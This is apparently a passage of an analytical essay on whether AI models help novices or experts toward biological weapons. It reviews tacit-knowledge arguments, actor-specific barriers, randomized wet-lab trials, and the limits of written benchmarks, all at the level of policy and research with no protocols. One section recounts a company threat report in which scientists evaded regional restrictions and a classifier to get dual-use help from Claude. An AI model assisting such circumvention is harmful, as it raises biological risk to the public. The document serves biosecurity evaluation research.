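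Many critics fault the benchmarks, but they disagree about whether the tests overstate or understate the risk. Ho and Berg (2025) examined eight AI developers' published biological evaluations in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research institute Epoch AI. They too found the evidence inadequate, partly because written tests and text-based trials do not measure physical skill or the difficulty of getting access to a suitable laboratory. A high score on such a test could easily overstate the danger. Brent and McKelvey, however, think flawed benchmarks have led assessors to understate it. Both views can be right about different tests, so a benchmark's flaws do not show that the real risk is higher than its results suggest.

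Ho and Berg, though, give Brent and McKelvey some independent support on the main point. They think sceptics probably overstate the importance of somatic tacit knowledge at least somewhat, because expert virologists do not seem to treat it as much more important than other obstacles. Overall, they conclude that existing evaluations give no strong evidence that AI enables amateurs to make biological weapons, but that nobody can rule it out. Moulange believes AI results on a hard virology test refuted the claim that the tacit knowledge barrier would always hold, but he concedes that written tests cannot easily measure physical handling.

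Brent and McKelvey want developers to build new benchmarks around the structure of whole tasks. They do not expect this to be enough, and they write in the June version that it may already be too late to put such benchmarks to meaningful use.

### What one self-taught man shows

Brent and McKelvey's main evidence from outside the biology laboratory is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work alone in 2011. He had no formal scientific training and relied heavily on online sources. They devote a chapter to the technical proficiency he reached without an apprenticeship. They argue from his case that if one untrained person can teach himself this much, nobody should rely on a lack of training to keep others from doing the same.

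One success shows that the task is possible, but it is much weaker evidence of how difficult the task is, because nobody knows how many people tried. Three independent attempts, each with a one in two chance of success, will produce at least one success with a probability of about 0.88. For 200 attempts with a one in a hundred chance each, the probability is about 0.87. A single known success therefore can't show whether the barrier stops 99 people in 100 or only half of them. The case was also chosen because the person succeeded, and people who give up early rarely leave a record to study.

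For some purposes, it is enough to know that the barrier can be passed. A government worried about very large harms would not be reassured by a 99% failure rate if it expected hundreds of attempts. But to assume in a threat model that a novice has a realistic chance of success, we need a success rate, and one case cannot provide it.

The case is also weaker evidence than it seems that tacit knowledge is unnecessary. According to Turner, the man's notes show that following written instructions was not enough, and that he repeatedly had to solve unexpected problems and choose between options to suit his circumstances. This is good evidence that a person can gain tacit knowledge through practice, without a teacher. It fits the SecureBio position better than the claim that the work does not require such knowledge. Turner concludes that persistence and repeated problem-solving can substitute for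 formal expertise. But persistence is also scarce, so a barrier that takes unusual determination to overcome still stops most people who try.

All this happened more than a decade before people could ask a chatbot for help, so his success shows what self-teaching could do without AI. Uplift is the difference AI makes beyond that. If the internet was already enough for someone so persistent, AI would have added little for him, perhaps only speed. Its larger effect would be on people who would otherwise have given up, and his case cannot show how many of them there are or how far they would get.

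### From chemistry to living material

Brent and McKelvey answer the objection that chemistry is not biology by asserting that the man's chemical operations were considerably more complex than the laboratory work on animal viruses they compare them to. They reason that if he could teach himself that chemistry, others can teach themselves the virus work.

This assumes that more complex tasks are harder to learn. Rebuilding a clock is more complex than keeping an orchid alive, but many people who could rebuild the clock would fail to keep the orchid alive. A half-finished clock does not change overnight, whereas an orchid keeps responding to temperature, moisture and the organisms in its pot. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that biological agents are similarly sensitive to handling and to their surroundings. She notes that the American and Soviet programmes both at times had contamination problems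 they could not overcome, although neither lacked trained people.

Her examples come from large programmes, so they may exaggerate how much this sensitivity would trouble someone working on a small scale. But the comparison of complexity does not answer her argument, because sensitivity is a different property. The comparison also rests on the authors' judgement, since there is no accepted scale for ranking a chemical procedure against a biological one. SecureBio's estimates are more useful here because they are about biology. If they are roughly right, the case that beginners can learn basic biological technique does not need the Norwegian example.

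### From single tasks to a working whole

Neither argument is strong on system integration. In the earlier ten-step example, a second try at each step helped a great deal, provided that failures were visible at once. Recognising failures therefore matters, and Jia and colleagues estimate that learning to spot common ones takes weeks to months. But the example holds only if steps that work separately also work together. When they don't, someone has to adjust them to one another or find out why they clash, and those skills are in the last two rows of the table.

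Jia and colleagues at SecureBio partly answer the claim that teams hold knowledge that no individual has. They describe communal tacit knowledge as coordinated expertise that can, in principle, consist of the weak and somatic kinds. On this view, a team's know-how is made of pieces that individuals could learn. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley disagrees because she thinks a team's knowledge exceeds the sum of what its members know. Even if Jia and colleagues are right, a person working alone would have to learn all the pieces, and some of them take years.

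Their essay is about non-experts who carry out laboratory procedures, so its learning times do not cover the later stages in which large programmes so often got stuck. They would presumably reply that not every harmful outcome requires those stages. That is a fair response to anyone who treats every biological attack as a small version of the Soviet programme. It does not resolve the integration problem for Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's narrower claim, which concerns weapons that cause mass casualties.

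Brent and McKelvey's case study is more relevant here than any count of graduates, because it describes a man who took a project with several stages from the first idea to the end. He worked alone and had all the know-how himself, so there was no team to coordinate and no communal knowledge to lose. The case shows that one person can sometimes integrate all the stages of a project if it is small enough. It offers no guide to work that needs several specialists, and neither do the AI conversations in the paper, which concern guidance on a single laboratory task.

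## The case that the barrier depends on the actor

The Norwegian who taught himself chemistry, the staff at Stepnogorsk and the students at iGEM all had physical work to do, but they got stuck on different parts of it. A third position holds that there is no single physical barrier, because a lone novice, a trained scientist, an armed group with workshops and a state each lack something different. The same AI system could then be nearly useless to one and valuable to another. On this view, AI may help novices least, though they are the people most studies test, and give more help to people who already have skill and equipment.

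### What each actor lacks

AI helps an actor a great deal only if it relieves the constraint that limits that actor most. A lone novice may have a plan but lacks manual technique, equipment, and the judgement to notice when something has gone wrong. AI can improve the plan, but the novice is still weak at several of the later steps. A trained scientist has technique and usually a place to work, but may know little about neighbouring fields and have little time to learn. An armed group with workshops can already make, repair and test things, though it may have few programmers or scientists. A state can hire nearly anyone, but it tends to run short of the few specialists who know more than the published literature, and it can suffer from the organisational faults that slowed the Soviet programme.

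Other analysts make similar distinctions. CSET, a security research centre at Georgetown University, finds that novices and experts can both cause biological harm without AI, and that the effect of AI tools on the risk varies by scenario. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) separates two risks, and a test for one can easily miss the other. The first is that AI may lower the barrier to entry by reducing the expertise needed to use advanced biological tools. The second is that it may raise the ceiling of harm by helping sophisticated actors develop worse threats than they otherwise could.

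These categories are useful only if people define them the same way, and at present they don't. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, collected the descriptions of threat actors in twelve AI developers' safety policies. Several policies contained none. Someone with a scientific or technical education has a "basic" background under Anthropic's policy but is a "medium-skilled actor" under Microsoft's. OpenAI's "novice" has a basic relevant technical background, while the novice in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) has less than undergraduate-level biology and only basic facilities at home. Two studies of "novice uplift" can therefore be about quite different people.

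Zhang wants evaluators to specify six attributes of an actor before testing: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The labels "novice" and "expert" describe only one or two of these. The list fits the third position because two people with the same knowledge can differ in all the other attributes.

### Why experts might benefit first

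Some people argue for concentrating on expert uplift because an expert knows what to ask, can recognise a bad answer, and has the practical skill to act on a good one. When a model improves at biology, experts should therefore benefit before novices do. By the time a novice with AI can complete a difficult laboratory task, people with partial expertise will have been using the same ability for a while to get past their own sticking points. On this view, a developer that waits for novices to succeed before adding safeguards will have waited too long. Proponents also point to past attackers with scientific degrees, such as Ivins and some members of Aum Shinrikyo.

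Developers' tests give some support to the claim about judgement. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. Some errors were large, including figures that turned out to be guesses. The biology experts who tested the model gave it a median uplift score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in adjacent fields. Nobody gave it a 4, the score for insight comparable to a world-leading expert's.

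For the same reason, tests written by experts may exaggerate a model's value to a beginner, as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* points out in its report on the large wet-lab trial with novices.

Direct comparisons of the two groups are rare. In an OpenAI test from January 2024, access to a model raised accuracy on written planning tasks by 0.88 points out of ten for 50 biologists with doctorates and by 0.25 points for 50 students. Neither gain was statistically significant, and the model is long out of date. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports that experts expected one AI capability to help capable groups and highly skilled individuals, without listing novices, but expected another to help novices as well.

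Some results instead suggest that beginners have the most to gain from AI, at least on written tasks, because it can't teach experts what they already know. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on written biosecurity tasks as novices with only the internet. Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four question sets that experts had answered. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them.

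This suggests that AI may give the most uplift to people in between, who have training but in the wrong speciality. Anthropic's system card describes a planning exercise in which five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to devise a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the work of the two plant-disease teams from that of the three general microbiology teams, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Five teams is a tiny sample, and nobody had to carry out the plans, but AI seems to have made up for most of the difference in specialist knowledge among people who were already scientists.

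The capability thresholds in the same system card don't show that novices benefit before experts, because the two thresholds differ in difficulty. The first is for a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background with known weapons. The second concerns new weapons, and is for a model that could replace the rare specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. As a precaution, Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached the first threshold, and it judges that the model has not reached the second. A model can save an expert weeks of work without coming close to replacing a world-leading one.

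### Skill against numbers

Experts could benefit earlier and still matter less, because there are few of them. The imbalance in the earlier calculation with biology graduates grows if only people with doctorates count as trained. In a country of 300 million people, 200,000 of them with doctorates, would-be attackers without a doctorate would outnumber those with one by about 1,500 to 1.

Experts disagree considerably about how seriously to take lone attackers, as GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* notes. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* places most of the risk with numerous, poorly resourced actors, because many people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available. That condition assumes that AI or something else has already removed much of the physical barrier.

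Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, modelled the trade-off between skill and numbers. In their model, actors differ in power, and weak actors are far more common than strong ones. The chance of success at each step rises with power along an S-shaped curve. If $f(x)$ is the number of actors with power $x$, and $s(x)$ is their chance of succeeding at one step, the expected number of successes from those actors in a task of $n$ independent steps is

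$$f(x)\,s(x)^n$$

When a task has many steps, the most likely perpetrator is a powerful actor, even though there are far more weak actors. As the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely perpetrators.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 1,500 novices has a 0.5 chance of completing each step and the one trained attacker has a 0.95 chance. In a five-step task, the novices together would produce about 60 times as many expected successes as the trained attacker. In a ten-step task, they would produce about 2.4 times as many. In a fifteen-step task, the trained attacker would produce about ten times as many as all the novices together.

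The effect of AI on this balance depends on the kind of help it gives. If AI raises everyone's chance at a step by the same proportion, the ratio doesn't change, and most of the extra attacks come from the group that was already the more likely source. If AI makes a step certain for everyone, the novices' chance of overall success doubles while the trained attacker's rises by only about a twentieth, so the argument about numbers is strongest in this case. The argument about expertise is strongest if AI remains a tool that takes judgement to use, because help that only skilled people can use shifts the balance towards experts.

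Sandberg and Nelson also find that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits an actor most, as in the earlier ten-step example with one weak step. The comparison between novices and the trained attacker is also sensitive to numbers that nobody has measured. If novices have a 0.4 chance of completing each step instead of 0.5, the trained attacker overtakes them at nine steps instead of twelve.

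Forecasts give an indirect idea of how people weigh the two groups. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the novice trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. If novices became five times as likely to cause an outbreak and nothing else changed, the total risk would double only if novices had accounted for a quarter of it beforehand. This inference is crude, because a model that good would help other people too, and some human-caused outbreaks are accidents. At best, it suggests that forecasters attribute a real but minority share of the risk to novices.

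### Working scientists in Anthropic's threat report

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes skilled people using AI outside a test. Its biology section covers five cases in which people used the company's Claude models for research that could support the development of biological weapons. The users were working scientists, most of them on state-supported projects, who got around restrictions that bar use of Claude in their regions. Some also obscured the purpose of their work. Anthropic banned the accounts, but in one case the operator returned within days.

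Anthropic does not assert that any of these scientists intended harm. The same research can lead to a treatment or a weapon, so it is often hard to infer someone's purpose from a technical question. People with harmful aims also have good reason to make their work look medical, and Anthropic regards open malice as a sign that someone is not very sophisticated. Researchers may not know the purpose of their own work. Most of the thousands of scientists in the Soviet weapons programme thought they were doing basic or defensive research.

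At least some of these users had training and access to laboratories before AI arrived, so they did not face a beginner's barriers. Anthropic says that Claude's help with dual-use research ranged from organising documents to speeding up the science itself. In one case, its safeguards confined the user to weaker models, and the company judged the uplift limited and mostly clerical. This is consistent with AI saving a trained researcher time, but it is weak support for the third position, because AI saves office workers time too. It is even weaker evidence about system integration. None of the five accounts ends in a weapon, so they cannot show whether the later stages that stopped larger programmes would also have stopped these scientists.

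The cases are more informative about safeguards. In two of them, Anthropic's automated filter let most of the work through, which the company says was by design. It had built the filter mainly to keep novices from information about known weapons, and these scientists were studying something else. Because the threat model included only novices, the filter did little about specialists. Anthropic concludes that it has to know who its users are, and that it can safely offer its strongest biological capabilities only through programmes for trusted users.

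Five cases chosen by one company cannot show how common such use is. Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel activity it had found, and it sees only its own models and the users it detects. The absence of novices means little, because a beginner whose request the filter blocked at once would hardly have made a notable case. In a wider search, covering 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions, the company found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Its statements about uplift are estimates, because there is no comparison with the same scientists working without AI. Anthropic also has an interest in how people interpret the cases, since they support its argument for trusted-user programmes.

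Other parts of the report fit the third position better. In the weapons software cases, people used Claude to write code for hardware they already had and understood, although a field test by one group, in Yemen, apparently failed. In cyber operations, by contrast, Anthropic finds that lone individuals now run campaigns that would have required many skilled operators a year earlier, and that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. If physical requirements account for the gap between different kinds of actor, one would expect AI to close that gap first in work done entirely on a computer.

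### Predictions for each kind of actor

| Actor | Usual limit | What the position predicts from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lone novice | Technique, equipment and judgement, all at once | Large gains on written tests, but little change in how often whole physical tasks succeed |
| Trained scientist | Time, and gaps outside their speciality | Faster work, and more uplift than a novice gets on the same physical task |
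| Armed group with workshops | Software and specialist knowledge | Prototypes sooner, with failures moving to testing and repair |
| State | A few scarce specialists, and organisation | More speed and volume at first, and new abilities only when AI can replace scarce specialists |

The prediction for states is the most contested. Moulange told 80,000 Hours that people should be deeply concerned about AI helping even a country like Russia to build things worse than any yet seen. Zhang quotes Anthropic's February 2026 admission that it could not confidently rule out an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, helping "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. But that uncertainty reflects the limits of the tests as much as the model's abilities.

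If novices with AI start completing whole laboratory tasks about as often as trained people do, skill matters less than the third position implies, and the differences between actors will fade as they have in cyber operations. If armed groups with hardware, workshops and AI-written software still fail for years to get the parts to work together, system integration is a barrier for nearly everyone, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues. The prediction about trained scientists is harder to check, because no published trial appears to have measured how much AI helps experienced people in a wet lab.

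## Can a chatbot teach a novice laboratory skills?

Both sides of the argument about skill make claims about how far a beginner with a good adviser would get in a laboratory. Researchers can test these claims by giving some novices a chatbot, withholding it from others and comparing how many in each group succeed. Few have done so. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* summarizes the only large trial published so far, which the research non-profit ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025.

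### How the trial worked

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a randomized trial of 153 people from the Boston area who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half of all participants came from biological subjects, so they were better prepared than the general public, though still beginners at laboratory work. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that developers use to block dangerous requests.

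All participants first took a four-hour class in using AI. They then worked four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks on five tasks: pipetting (measuring out small volumes of liquid), cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA), production of a harmless virus, and RNA quantification (measuring how much RNA, a genetic material, is present). Cell culture, cloning and virus production made up the core sequence. Before the trial began, the researchers registered success at all three as the main outcome, so they could not choose a more flattering measure afterwards.

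Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. The laboratory was fully equipped, but apart from safety training, nobody showed them how to use the equipment. They had to work out what they needed from a stock list that included irrelevant items, and they could try each task as often as they liked. They could not message anyone, post questions on forums or study at home. They were much closer to learning alone than biology students or iGEM teams are, although safety officers watched throughout.

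The assessors did not know which participants had used AI. Two coordinators who took no part in the assessment collected the samples and shuffled the two groups' samples together, so an assessor who expected AI to help could not favour its users. The participants knew which group they were in, which is unavoidable in a trial of this kind. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, was one of the main funders. The advisory board included Kathleen Vogel, who stresses in her work on the Soviet programme how hard it is to transfer such knowledge.

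### What the novices achieved

| Task | Succeeded with AI | Succeeded with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people with AI and five without it completed the core sequence. These figures cover everyone who started, including the 25 who left early or missed too many sessions. AI users did better at four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The closest was in cell culture, where a gap at least as wide as the one observed in AI's favour would appear by chance about 6 per cent of the time if AI made no difference. Researchers usually require less than 5 per cent.

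Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap in cell culture was wider and statistically significant, with about 80 per cent of AI users succeeding against 63 per cent of the others. But the researchers made several such comparisons, which raises the chance that one would be significant by luck. AI users also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner and with fewer attempts, which makes it more believable that AI helped with this task.

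More than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture within eight weeks, with no mentor and no AI. Experts had expected it to be hard for beginners because it requires sterile technique and judging by eye whether cells are healthy, skills people traditionally learn from a mentor. This is good evidence for Jia and colleagues' claim that people can learn basic technique in weeks, even without supervision. It also counts against any threat model in which a novice fails because of basic technique alone.

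Cloning and virus production were much harder than the researchers had expected, and fewer than one person in five succeeded at either. Sceptics can fairly cite these results, since a complete project would include steps at least as difficult. But the cloning task also required a lot of planning on a computer, so its low success rate does not show that participants failed for lack of manual skill.

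The trial also gives a real example of steps that are not independent. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so completing the core sequence meant succeeding at both cloning and virus production. In the internet group, about 14 people succeeded at cloning and nine at virus production. Five succeeded at both, whereas only one or two would be expected to if the two outcomes were independent. Multiplying the two success rates would therefore have underestimated the chance of completing the sequence by a factor of about three.

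The same counts show how fragile the main comparison is. About 14 AI users succeeded at virus production, five more than in the internet group, and about 12 succeeded at cloning, two fewer than in the internet group. But only four AI users happened to manage both, so the AI group finished one person behind in the main comparison.

### How large an effect the trial could have missed

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. The researchers had planned for 90 per cent power, assuming that about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group would complete the core sequence. With so few successes in either group, the trial had far less power than planned.

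If AI had truly doubled a novice's odds of completing the sequence, nine or ten of the 77 AI users would have completed it on average, against five people in the internet group. The researchers calculated that a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds only 36 per cent of the time and a tripling 73 per cent of the time. The result is therefore reasonable evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a doubling.

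The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the internet group, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Active Site acknowledges that one or two lucky participants can substantially change a result based on so few successes.

The researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences between people and between tasks. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62), and put the probability that it helps at all at about 86 per cent. Many people will find this the most useful single estimate, but the researchers chose the analysis after the trial had produced too few successes for the planned one.

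The model also estimates that AI raises the chance of completing the core sequence by about a third, although fewer people completed it with AI than without. The estimate draws on the tasks where AI users did better. This is reasonable if AI helps about equally with every task, but the estimate would be misleading if AI helps with cell culture and hardly at all with cloning.

AI users also got further through the tasks they did not finish. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate on every step except the last step of cloning. These steps are not separate pieces of evidence, because anyone who completes the fifth step of a task has also completed the first four. A more careful analysis puts the probability that AI helped people get further at between 81 and 96 per cent, depending on the task. Some of the people who got further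 might have finished with another month, while others may only have reached the point where most people get stuck.

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, draws two main lessons from it in an essay for METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. He considers the result evidence that AI posed less biological risk in mid-2025 than most experts had inferred from written tests. He also values the trial's baseline for what novices can do unaided, which people had disagreed about. If a later trial finds that AI raises success by 15 percentage points, say, people can compare that finding with this baseline.

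The result fits the prediction that a novice working alone with AI will do much better on written tests but only slightly better at whole physical tasks. It also fits a moderately large effect that the trial was too small to detect. Either way, it gives little reason to think that mid-2025 models turned most beginners into competent laboratory workers.

### What participants found helpful

AI users sent an average of 23 prompts a day and consulted the models more often than any single website. Yet both groups found YouTube more helpful, and the internet group could watch the same videos. Where people can learn a skill from free videos, the barrier was already falling before chatbots existed, and AI can add little uplift.

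Between weeks two and eight, AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped. The two groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so the researchers attribute the AI users' disappointment to the models rather than the difficulty of the work.

Some participants hardly used the AI, and four in ten never showed it a picture of their work. But neither how much people used it nor how many images they shared predicted success at cell culture, the only harder task with enough successes for this analysis. The researchers also found no sign that AI helped some kinds of people more than others, such as those with slightly more biology experience or higher reasoning scores. However, each group had fewer than 80 people, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference.

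This result has two possible explanations, and the researchers think both may be true. Novices may lack the background to notice a wrong answer or ask a good follow-up question, in which case better models will help only if their answers need less checking. Or a four-hour class may not have taught participants to use AI well, so the trial understates what more practised users could do. Participants' requests for materials fit the first explanation, because AI users submitted them sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to ask for the right things.

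### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

Those requests later became the subject of a separate study. In the cloning task, participants had to choose the right materials and a method before any bench work, and one would expect a chatbot to be most useful for this planning. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published a reanalysis of the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks, which shows where participants went wrong.

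Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials for the task. Under the original coding, 56 of them chose correctly, and 12 of those 56 succeeded. On those figures, 44 people had what they needed but failed at the bench, which makes lack of manual skill look like the main obstacle.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that this coding was too generous. Many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong options and then used the wrong ones. In the reanalysis, based on what each person used in their last attempt, 27 of the 60 had the wrong materials, and another four had the right materials but the wrong method.

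| AI group, cloning task | Original coding | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had a plan that could have worked | 56 | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among those with a workable plan | 21% | 41% |

Just over half of the people who requested materials had a plan that could not have worked, however skilled they were. This was partly because the models gave them wrong advice, which undermines the simplest sceptical interpretation of the trial, that AI supplied good information but people lacked the tacit knowledge to use it. The errors also support Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point that a novice cannot tell when an AI's advice is wrong.

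Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the success rate at the hands-on step could be as high as 41 per cent. The 29 people with a workable plan were not a random sample of the group. Someone careful enough to get the plan right may also be more careful at the bench, so the other 31 might have done worse even with the right plan. With that plan, about 25 of the 60 would have succeeded if the 31 had done as well as the 29, and still only 12 if none of the 31 had the necessary technique. The true figure probably lies between these two, but the data cannot show where.

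Judging people by their last attempt may also distort the figure. Someone who had a good plan, failed because of poor technique and then switched to a bad plan counts as a planning failure, which makes the hands-on step look easier than it was. The hands-on step looks harder than it was when someone found the right plan only in the final week and had little time to practise.

Even in the optimistic case, the uplift on this task would be only moderate. Twenty-five successes among 77 people is about 32 per cent, less than double the internet group's 18 per cent. A model that also improved people's technique, or persuaded more of them to attempt the task, could raise the success rate further. But correcting the plans alone would not have made cloning easy for most novices, since at least 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed.

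Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly written questions much better. The second change could matter a great deal to novices, who often don't know what to ask. The researchers expect that trials with newer models could find more uplift. This is a reasonable prediction about better advice, but people would still have to follow that advice at a bench.

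Nelly Mak is an author of both the reanalysis and the essay that Jia and colleagues had published nine days earlier, so the team was not neutral about the answer. But the main counts in the reanalysis come from notebooks that participants kept during the trial, which leaves much less room for opinion than an estimate of how long a skill takes to learn.

### Smaller trials

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a wet lab. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five could use only the internet. Three of the five AI users completed a common three-day laboratory procedure on their first attempt, compared with one of the other five. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in favour of the AI group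 would occur by chance about one time in four.

Participants who failed could try again, and one more person in each group succeeded, bringing the totals to four of five with AI and two of five without. The paper also gives the total without AI as three, but the discrepancy hardly matters with groups this small. More importantly, experts helped participants who got stuck, so the results do not show what anyone could do alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues also concluded that the procedure was too easy to show a clear difference between the groups.

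The observations of people at work are more useful than the counts. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and its instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button on equipment that had none. The volunteers also found it distracting and ended up relying on its text. The o1 model seemed to solve these problems, but reading its long answers slowed people down. The volunteers' preference for text is consistent with the popularity of YouTube in the larger trial, because a video of an expert at work is a demonstration, whereas the early model was describing a machine it had misidentified.

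Anthropic had run an even smaller pilot in 2024, described in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Eight people attempted fairly basic laboratory tasks, some with a version of Claude and some with only the internet. The company saw no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, which it took as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of a bottleneck than many people think. It went on to co-sponsor a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum.

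If nearly everyone in a trial succeeds, the trial can't show that AI helps. Active Site had the opposite problem, because nearly everyone failed at the core sequence. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend using a task that almost nobody can complete without AI. Such a task is good for detecting a large effect, since even a handful of successes with AI would stand out, but bad for detecting a modest one, since comparing the groups would then require a fair number of successes in both.

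The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has also studied novices in the laboratory. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that novices with access to an AI model can succeed at hard wet-lab tasks, and that those who interacted with it more were more likely to succeed. The institute gives no figures but hopes to publish more results later. The finding does not establish uplift, because there is no success rate for people without AI, and more than half of Active Site's internet group also succeeded at cell culture.

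The link between heavier use and success may exist because the model helped, or because determined people both ask more questions and do better work. In the larger trial, usage did not predict success, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a fairly strong link, so the two findings may not conflict. The tasks also differed, which could explain the different results.

Developers have also run laboratory tests that measure what the model contributes rather than what a novice could do with its help. OpenAI and the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio tested how well GPT-5 could propose and revise ideas over several rounds of real experiments. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a newer test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow an OpenAI model can carry out on its own.

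### Trials that cannot keep up

The novices used models that are now more than a year old, and no hands-on trial of novices with 2026 models appears to have been published, which is the main reason not to assume the 2025 result still holds. AI companies usually have days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new frontier models came out during the trial. The trial took a team of four more than a year and, according to Righetti's essay for METR, cost $1.9 million. Righetti thinks the shortage of people who can run such a study is a bigger obstacle than money.

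Righetti therefore proposes large trials about every six months, with quicker tests of each new model in between. Companies could use the trials to check whether they are interpreting the quick tests correctly. The plan depends on developers being able to correct mistakes. If a trial shows that a model is more dangerous than expected, its developer can strengthen the safeguards on a service it controls, but cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. Righetti also wants safeguards ready before a trial shows they are needed, because they take months to build.

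Romero-Severson and colleagues have a different view of what such studies are for. They think people vary too much, and success is too hard to measure, for tests of statistical significance to make sense. They would rather record in detail how people use AI at each stage and where they fail. The history of the cloning task gives some support to both views. It took a large trial with a comparison group to show that AI users had no clear advantage, and a close look at their notebooks to find out how many had been following a plan that could not work.

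### What a ready-made laboratory leaves out

All these trials placed novices in a working laboratory. At Active Site, participants did not have to obtain materials, buy, install or maintain equipment, or hide what they were doing. The virus they made was harmless and is generally considered simpler to make than some that cause disease. However, participants had only 156 hours and could not ask anyone for advice, which made the work harder.

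Participants also never had to join the tasks together. The researchers supplied the starting materials for virus production, so a participant's result did not depend on the quality of their own cloning. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* states that success at these separate tasks does not show that someone could set up a laboratory or carry out a complete project. Even the 5 or 6 per cent who completed the core sequence had succeeded at three separate exercises, not at one continuous process.

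Separating the work this way lets researchers assess a participant's later skills even if that person makes an early mistake. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend independent segments for this reason. But isolating each skill removes system integration, the problem that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers most important. The trials can therefore hardly test her claim about integration, though they can show that she overestimates how long it takes to learn a basic technique.

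The same limit applies to the argument that AI will help trained people more. Active Site would like to extend its method to people at other skill levels, such as those with doctorates, and in a piece published by METR, Righetti called for pilot studies of experts to start now. He expects these studies to be much harder to run because expert teams are difficult to recruit, research with dangerous applications needs closer oversight, and success is harder to define in new research than in an established procedure.

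## Do written tests predict laboratory performance?

Active Site's participants handled real samples, which is unusual. Most evidence about AI and biological skill comes from written tests in which people, or models on their own, answer questions and write plans. For example, the biological safety tests in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) include question sets on protocols, troubleshooting and virology.

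Written tests can cost more or less than the laboratory trial. METR compares the trial's $1.9 million with an estimated $0.4 million for one leading set of biology questions and $2.9 million for another. The main advantage of written tests is speed, because testers can run a finished set of questions on each new model within days. SecureBio received early access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings on 30 October, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). An eight-week laboratory trial that began on 26 October would have ended about five weeks after the model's public release.

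A model's score on a written test predicts how well its users will do physical work only if the questions cover what people get stuck on in practice. Users must also be able to get answers as good as those the model gives an examiner, and to notice when an answer is wrong. Finally, a lack of information must be what limits them.

### What the Virology Capabilities Test measures

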